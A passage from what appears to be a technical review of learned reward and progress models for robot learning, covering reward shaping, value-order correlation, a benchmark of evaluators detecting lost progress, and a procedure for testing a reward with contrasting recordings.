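| Score minus 1 | −11.2 | −3.85 |

When the reward is the score itself, a robot gives up a lot of reward by finishing. Verghese and Atkeson's robot put off completion for this reason until they subtracted 1 from each reward. HOLD's reward also penalizes every step, which may help explain why its regression version did better with this reward than with one based on changes in the score, at any of five reward scales. The penalty did not stop the robot from matching the arm's pose and leaving the puck, so the score still has to respond to the object.

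Small bonuses along the way can cause similar trouble. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favor longer attempts. A bonus given once per milestone can't accumulate this way, but it may still change which attempt gets the highest total reward.

A robot can also collect such bonuses by going in circles. *ELLA* (2021) cites Randløv and Alstrøm's agent, which learned to ride a bicycle around its goal and earned reward on every lap. Without discounting, changes in score add up to zero over a loop because the last score equals the first. If the reward counts backward movement as zero, as Verghese and Atkeson's object-motion formula does, the changes no longer cancel. Without the formula's penalty of 1 per step, a robot could earn more by opening and shutting the door repeatedly than by opening it once.

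### Adding a learned score to a true success signal

Reward shaping means adding extra reward to guide a robot towards a goal that it would otherwise rarely reach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults in shaping to extra rewards that lacked a particular form. That form is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one and Φ, the potential, can be any function of the situation, including a learned progress score. The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* establishes that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other addition can change it unless one knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless.)

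Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The robot's behavior affects only the first term, which depends on where it stops. Designers remove this term by setting the potential to zero when the attempt ends. The shaping rewards then add up to the same constant for every attempt, as *Tev* (2026), a paper on training language agents, explains. Nie and colleagues follow the same rule.

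The rule changes when a retry is worthwhile after a near-miss. Assume true success gives a reward of 1, the first toy score supplies the potential, a failed retry again leaves the hand at 0.7, and there is no discounting. If the robot keeps its final score, a failed retry loses 0.24 and a successful one gains 1.09, so a retry is worthwhile only if it works more than 0.24/(0.24 + 1.09) ≈ 18% of the time. If the potential goes to zero at the end, the robot loses the 0.86 whatever it does, so any chance of success justifies a retry.

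This guarantee depends on the reward to which the shaping is added. Ma and colleagues write VIP's reward as

R = (1 − γ)S(o′) + [γS(o′) − S(o)]

and point out that the part in square brackets preserves the best policy. However, it preserves the best policy for the first part, which is VIP's own score. True success does not appear in the formula, so if the score peaks at a near-miss, the shaping leaves the peak there.

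Tan and colleagues add a success reward of 1, but their system gives it whenever its own progress score reaches 0.95. With the first toy reward, the near-miss averages 0.86, and noise in the two cues would push about 15% of frames over that threshold. If the noise were independent from frame to frame, a robot that hovered at the near-miss for ten frames would have a 79% chance of triggering a false success. The shaping formula can't correct this error because it is in the success signal.

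The shaping term still seems to matter a great deal. On three real tasks, success averaged 85.0% with shaping and 41.3% without it, because the robot without shaping tended to stall in states that were nearly good enough. In simulation, shaping hardly changed final success (81.0%, against 79.9% with a success signal alone) but reduced the attempts needed to get most of the way to that rate from 560 to 395. The robot reached a similar policy sooner, which is roughly what the theorem would suggest.

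A bad potential can also delay learning, so a robot with limited training time may not find the best policy, even though shaping leaves that policy unchanged in theory. Until the robot first succeeds, only the learned score distinguishes one attempt from another, as *Tev* notes for groups of attempts in which none succeeds. Nie and colleagues trained policies on four sets of ten simulated tasks, using either the success signal alone or the signal plus shaping. After 200,000 steps, shaping with Robometer's progress score had lowered average success from 66.4% to 56.4% in one set and raised it from 47.4% to 60.6% in another. Shaping with their own model, which was trained to recognise lost progress, beat the success signal alone by about 10 to 28 percentage points in all four sets.

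### What a smooth landscape can show

Ma and colleagues attribute much of VIP's success to the smoothness of its score. VIP's distance to the final image had fewer bumps (steps in the wrong direction) than the other networks' distances, but it still had about 12 in each 50-frame recording of a real robot.

They also plotted how often each size of reward occurred. Compared with R3M, VIP gave about 20% more rewards in the smallest positive range, fewer negative rewards and almost no extreme ones. A reward like this is easier to learn from because the robot gets frequent, small positive rewards and few sudden penalties.

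But smoothness does not show that the highest point is the finished task. Apart from noise in the cues, the first toy reward rises smoothly on a steady success, and every step earns the same small reward, yet the near-miss scores 0.86. A reward that measured only elapsed time would pass both of VIP's tests, because neither compares a success with a failure.

The search experiment in the simulated kitchen is better evidence because the simulator checked whether the robot had done the task. Stronger search raised VIP's success rate to 44% but often lowered the rates of the closest competing networks. A high score from VIP was evidently a better sign of a finished task than a high score from those networks.

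Even so, more than half of the VIP runs failed. These were the easier versions of the tasks, in which the gripper started near the object. The success rate was also cumulative, so it would count an attempt that reached the goal and then moved away from it. The failures are hard to interpret, because a search that plans only 12 steps can get stuck even if the reward is highest at the correct state.

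VIP's rewards agreed closely with hand-designed rewards from at least one camera on 8 of the 12 tasks, with an R² as high as 0.95 (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hand-designed reward partly depends on the arm. It combines the object's error, the arm's error, a bonus for approaching the object and a bonus for getting the object nearly into place. A score that mostly followed the arm could therefore agree with it quite well.

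Suppose that in the toy case the hand-designed reward gives equal weight to hand and object, and half of the attempts are near-misses in which the object never moves. Without noise, the first toy reward still has a correlation of 0.89 with the hand-designed one (R² of 0.78). Ma and colleagues' data came from attempts the search itself produced, and VIP agreed best with the hand-designed reward on the successful ones. In a success, the arm and the object both end up where they should, so close agreement there can't show which of them VIP was tracking.

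## Testing whether the score follows the task

A score that rises smoothly through successful recordings may be tracking the object, the hand or elapsed time, since all three advance together. An engineer can find out which only by scoring attempts in which the three don't advance together. The most common published measure uses clean successes, so it can't distinguish them.

### What agreement with frame order shows

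Value-order correlation (VOC) compares the order of a model's scores with the order of the frames. The model scores K frames from a video of a successful attempt, and

VOC = rank correlation between (s_1, …, s_K) and (1, …, K).

If five frames in a row score 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, only the second and third are out of order, and VOC is 0.9. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 would give a perfect 1, because only the ranks count. (Some studies use the ordinary Pearson correlation instead, which also depends on the spacing of the scores.)

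A good progress score should do well on this test, but a score can also do well without using the images. In their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues included a control that returns only the fraction of the video that has elapsed. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any real model.

VOC also has to leave out the most informative attempts, those with failures or recoveries. Qin and colleagues exclude these recordings when they compute it. A correct score should fall when the robot drops a cup, but that would lower the model's VOC. Tian and colleagues add that a robot can advance steadily and still topple a bowl on the way.

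Testing whether a reward detects lost progress requires checking the steps where the task went backward. On RRM-Bench-1K, the survey's benchmark, RoboReward-4B had a VOC of 0.807, but only 20.9% of its "backward" answers were right (precision) and it found only 4.4% of the backward steps (recall), for an F1 of 0.072. RoboReward has only five grades, and its output stayed the same on 73% of the steps. The few changes it makes during successful attempts mostly go up, which is enough for a high VOC.

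The table also gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well the final scores rank attempts at the same task by the amount completed. PRIMO-R1 is a VLM trained to reason about progress in video.

| Evaluator | VOC | τ for final scores | F1 on backward steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.154 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
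| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0-4B | 0.598 | 0.311 | 0.242 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

The last column needs its own baseline, a rule that labels every step "backward". About 9.8% of the steps go backward, so this rule would have a precision of 0.098, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.178. RoboReward and PRIMO-R1 score lower than that, and Robometer scores only slightly higher.

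Among the specialised reward models, VOC poorly predicts how well a model detects backward steps. Liang and colleagues found that in 52 of 153 pairs of these models, the one with the higher VOC had the lower F1 on backward steps. The two measures agreed better across general-purpose VLMs.

A high VOC doesn't show that the model used the instruction either. Ma and colleagues checked this for GVL by scoring videos of 13 tasks against all 13 task descriptions. The matching description gave the highest VOC for 9 of the tasks. Chen and colleagues, who warn that VOC measures only temporal order, checked TOPReward's scores directly. For 150 successful attempts, the average log-probability of "true" was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. The drop is clear, but instructions from other tasks are easy to reject. A harder test would use a closer mismatch,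 such as an instruction that names the drawer next to the correct one.

VOC can also mislead when the test video shows people but the reward is for a robot, as it did with HOLD. The table gives the correlations behind that result. Alakuijala and colleagues also used these correlations to decide when to stop training the reward models.

| Version of HOLD | Network | Correlation with frame order | Better network for training robots |
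|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | ViViT | 0.671 | Yes |
| Regression | ResNet-50, one frame | 0.714 | No |
| Regression | ResNet-50, three frames | 0.714 | No |
| Contrastive | ResNet-50 | 0.625 | Yes |
| Contrastive | ViT | 0.656 | No |

The network with the lowest correlation in the table gave the best results on the pushing task. Alakuijala and colleagues attribute this result to the change from human video to a simulated robot. Five networks are too few to show that ordering human frames well is harmful.

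### A benchmark where progress can be lost

In more than half of the attempts recorded in RRM-Bench-1K (November 2026), progress on the task reverses at least once. Liang and colleagues took the recordings from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standard tasks with real robots. The recordings cover 52 tasks and five kinds of robot, and the failures arose while the policies were running. The 1,117 videos include several camera views of the same attempt, and some show only part of an attempt with a narrower instruction, so there are far fewer independent attempts than videos.

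The labels must record what the robot has achieved at each moment. For each task, Liang and colleagues first list the conditions that earn credit and when that credit is lost. The robot loses credit for an object that must stay in place if it knocks the object away, but it keeps credit for a required action after moving on. Annotators then go through the video and mark completions, failed attempts and losses, starting from events a model proposed. A program turns these marks into a score over time.

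In one attempt, a robot had to put books back on a shelf. It met two of the four conditions and failed three times along the way. At 19.6 seconds, it swept the shelved book and the shelf off the table, and the label fell to zero. A second label, which only adds up completed actions, ended at 0.25.

Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine models on this attempt. Five models' scores dropped to 0.05 or below when the shelf fell. Flora-Rewarder's score stayed near 0.5, and those of PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before the fall. All three have a much higher VOC than Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B, whose score did drop. The researchers chose the attempt because it contained reversals, so it illustrates the fault but doesn't show how common it is.

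Three contrast sets collect attempts that share a cue but deserve different scores:

- Motion without effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper. An attempt that achieved the effect should score higher.
- Broken constraints, such as a wrong object, a wrong destination or a skipped item. The grasp and release may all be fine, but the attempt that followed the instruction should score higher.
- Lost results, in which something the robot achieved comes undone. The score should fall when that happens.

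(A fourth set varies the camera view, and most models became less accurate with a poor view.)

The best models judge whole attempts quite well. In 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. The top-scoring attempt was the most complete in 85% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% with Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice.

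The 34 failures in the first two contrast sets separate the models more sharply. Liang and colleagues counted how many scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. The difference between 3% and 9% is two failures, so only the gap between the first three models and the two VLAC models is informative.

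None of the 27 evaluators reliably detects when a task loses progress. RoboReward's score hardly changes, while most specialised models report losses too often. The median specialised model reports a loss on a quarter of the steps where the task is advancing. General-purpose VLMs that receive the whole video in one request rarely report losses, and detect between 7.5% and 24.4% of those that occur.

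How often models detect a loss depends heavily on its cause. Liang and colleagues compared how often each model reported a loss after each kind of event with its overall rate. After a drop or a failed release, every general-purpose VLM exceeded its overall rate by 10 to 36 percentage points. After a placement at the wrong destination, none exceeded it by more than 4 points. Robometer exceeded its own overall rate by 19 points after these wrong placements, but no specialised model detected more than half of the losses they caused.

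A neat placement in the wrong basket looks like progress to anyone who hasn't checked the instruction, whereas a falling object looks like a setback. In one video, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion after the robot released a product into the wrong basket.

The models were better at detecting the loss of an earlier achievement, such as the shelved book. Robometer detected 55% of these losses, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68%. VLAC-Cut, the specialised model with the best F1 on backward steps in single-view tests, detected 15%. However, all 66 losses come from just seven attempts.

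About half of the backward steps in the benchmark need similar caution. They come at the end of a failed try because the program then takes away temporary credit it gave during the try. A strict model that never gave this credit would leave its score unchanged, and the benchmark would count that as a missed loss. The low scores therefore partly reflect the labelling rule. The wrong-basket result doesn't depend on this rule, since the models react to drops but not to the wrong basket.

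Liang and colleagues compared each evaluator's score with both elapsed time and the task-state label on attempts that went backward or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score followed elapsed time more closely than the label on most of these attempts. This was true of 75% of the attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The typical difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05, so the tendency to follow elapsed time was slight.

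Four series of specialised models have a smaller and a larger version, and the larger version's macro-F1 differed from the smaller's by between −0.007 and +0.027. RynnValue, for instance, scored 0.509 with 4 billion parameters and 0.511 with 8 billion. None of the models exceeds 8 billion parameters, so these results can't rule out gains from much larger models. They suggest that a builder whose reward misses losses should look at the training data before buying more computing power.

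Liang and colleagues also asked each general-purpose VLM about two moments at a time instead of the whole video. GPT-6.1 Sol then found more of the backward steps (35.5%, up from 24.4%), but a smaller share of its reports were right (32.6%, down from 73.6%). All seven VLMs showed the same trade-off. A benchmark result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and choice of frames, and may not hold if either changes.

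### A small test for one task

A public benchmark is unlikely to include the builder's own robot, camera and objects, but the builder can test a reward on a single task with an afternoon or two of recording. For "put the cup on the plate", the procedure could go like this.

1. Write down what counts as done. The cup stands upright on the plate, the gripper has let go, and both are still true two seconds later. If something knocks the cup off, the task is undone again.
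2. List what usually comes with success: the arm's path and final pose, a release, something standing on the plate, the passing of time, and perhaps a change of camera angle.
3. For each cue, record pairs that share the cue and differ in the outcome. Someone can steer the robot with handheld controllers, as the *RoboValue* researchers did, or replay a recorded arm motion after moving the cup a few centimetres.
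4. Score the pairs with the reward model and with trivial controls, such as a clock and a score based only on the gripper's position.
5. Report each kind of failure separately. An average can hide the important one, as Robometer's overall AUROC hid its near-chance result on wrong drawers.
6. Decide which errors the intended use can tolerate.

The table lists possible pairs. In the last three rows, both halves of each pair use the same video or scene, so only the cue or the instruction changes.

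| Pair | What stays the same | Expected order | What another result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the plate; gripper closes beside the cup and finishes the path | Arm's path and timing | Cup on the plate scores higher | The score follows the arm |
| Cup on the plate; cup neatly beside the plate | Grasp, carrying and release | Cup on the plate scores higher | Any tidy placement earns the reward |
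| Cup on the plate; bowl on the plate | Destination and final arm pose | Cup scores higher | The model ignores which object the instruction names |
| Cup released on the plate; cup held just above it | Nearly the whole final image | Released cup scores higher | The score follows overall resemblance, or the camera can't show the gap |
| Cup stays on the plate; arm knocks it off while withdrawing | Everything up to the release | Cup that stays scores higher, and the other score falls after the knock | The score keeps paying for a result that is gone |
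| A missed grasp; the same video with five seconds of waiting added | Task state | Equal | The score counts time or frames |
| Unfinished scene; the same scene after the camera moves towards the goal view | Task state and arm | Equal | The score follows the camera |
| Successful video with its own instruction; the same video with "put the cup on the napkin" | Every image | Own instruction scores higher | The model ignores the destination in the instruction |

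The controls test both the recordings and the model. In the missed-grasp pair, the gripper-only score should be the same for both videos. If it is usually higher for the success, the arm's path differed and the pair doesn't isolate the object. The clock should give equal scores to the two videos in any pair of equal length. Scoring one video several times also helps, because some models give slightly different scores to the same input, and a gap between two videos that is smaller than this variation means little.

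Ten pairs for each kind of failure are a reasonable start. A score that ranked pairs at random would get nine or more of ten right only about 1% of the time, and eight or more about 5% of the time. But a score that only weakly prefers successes could still do well on ten pairs. The toy reward trained only on successes gives a success 0.95 on average and a near-miss 0.86, with noise that has a standard deviation of about 0.085. It would rank a single pair correctly about 77% of the time and get nine or more of ten right in roughly 30% of tests. The version trained with failures would rank a pair correctly 99% of the time. The average gap between success and failure scores is therefore as important as the number of correct pairs.

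A test has to scale the scores the same way the robot will. TOPReward does badly on some of RRM-Bench-1K's tests, and picks the most complete attempt in only 38% of cases. With the same underlying VLM, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.939 for telling 150 successes from 129 failures. Their success score combines two prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the difference may come from rescaling. RRM-Bench-1K rescaled each attempt's TOPReward scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. A failure whose last frame scores highest then ends on 1, just as a success does. Chen and colleagues use this rescaling to plot progress within an attempt, but they compare attempts with unscaled scores.

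Testing whether a score recognises a recovery takes three recordings instead of two. *RoboValue*, which covers 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, starts all three from the same kind of mistake. The robot carries on without correcting it in the first, corrects it in the second, and tries but fails to correct it in the third. If the mistake is that the cup tips over on the plate, the score should recover only when the cup is upright again. A score that also rises during the failed correction is responding to the effort. *RoboValue* marks the moment when the outcome becomes visible, so that a model isn't penalised for waiting until then. In its tests, even models with good progress estimates struggled to recognise a successful correction.

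### How strict to be

A model used to filter recordings only has to rank them correctly, and several models already rank whole attempts well on RRM-Bench-1K. All the attempts in the top tenth by Robometer's final score were complete, as were 93% of those in the top tenth by RoboReward's, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward had the lowest F1 on backward steps among the specialised models, but that weakness need not rule it out for filtering.

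The pairs still matter because a filter works only as well as it ranks the failures in that particular collection. Robometer would have been a poor filter for *CriticHack*'s second drawer layout. If many of the recordings show a cup beside the plate, the builder should check the second row of the table first.

If the score is used to decide when a robot should stop, the test that matters is whether it can tell a cup held just above the plate from one released onto it. A score that crosses the stopping threshold too early would stop the robot before it lets go of the cup.

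Stopping after a mistake is harder. Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, flag a failure when Robometer's predicted progress drops or stops rising over a short window. To illustrate the method, they chose examples that include a spill, which produces a sharp drop, and an attempt that stalls. On RRM-Bench-1K, Robometer wrongly scored about 13% of forward steps as a loss of progress. At that rate, 15 seconds of steady progress with one score per second would produce about two false alarms, so a single drop is not a safe reason to stop.

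A threshold set on known successes can limit such alarms. SAFE, a failure detector in the survey, raises an alarm when its running failure score exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful attempts. A builder can then record how many failures the detector catches and how late it catches them.

A model that does well in a test may still be hard to use on a robot. The VLMs that scored whole videos in RRM-Bench-1K received later frames along with earlier ones, but a robot in the middle of a task has no later frames to supply. Large VLMs can also be slow, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model for frequent updates and a large one only at uncertain or important moments.

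Whether to stop the robot also depends on whether it can recover. If a cup rolls a few centimetres away, the robot has lost progress, but it should carry on if it can pick the cup up again. A progress score doesn't measure the robot's ability to recover, so the builder needs either a model that predicts the chance of eventual success or a rule about which mistakes the robot can repair.

**Training a policy** is the most demanding use of the score. Ranking attempts correctly is not enough, because any kind of failure that scores above the average attempt becomes more common, according to the growth formula from the drawer experiments.

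Suppose the robot places the cup correctly in 20% of attempts, puts it beside the plate in 20% and misses it in 60%, with average scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The overall average is 0.44. The reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, but placements beside the plate will increase until the overall average passes 0.7, because they score above average. For training, the builder should therefore compare each row's failures with the average attempt as well as with the successes. The longer-lasting pairs also matter, because a robot that can earn reward by waiting or hovering near the plate has plenty of time to learn to do so.

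Liang and colleagues conclude in their survey that none of the models they tested is accurate enough to guide a policy step by step. That may be too strict in practice. Robometer misses most lost progress but has still raised success on real tasks, where it happened to give low scores to the robot's common failures. Nobody could have known that from its VOC, though, and a robot's improvement doesn't prove that the reward is accurate, because exploration and the starting policy also affect the result.

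They recommend testing a reward on recordings first, then using it to choose among candidate actions, then for limited policy updates, and only then for full training. The recordings go out of date because a policy halfway through training fails in ways the first policy never did. The builder should therefore score a fresh sample of its attempts from time to time and have a person check where the cup ended up.
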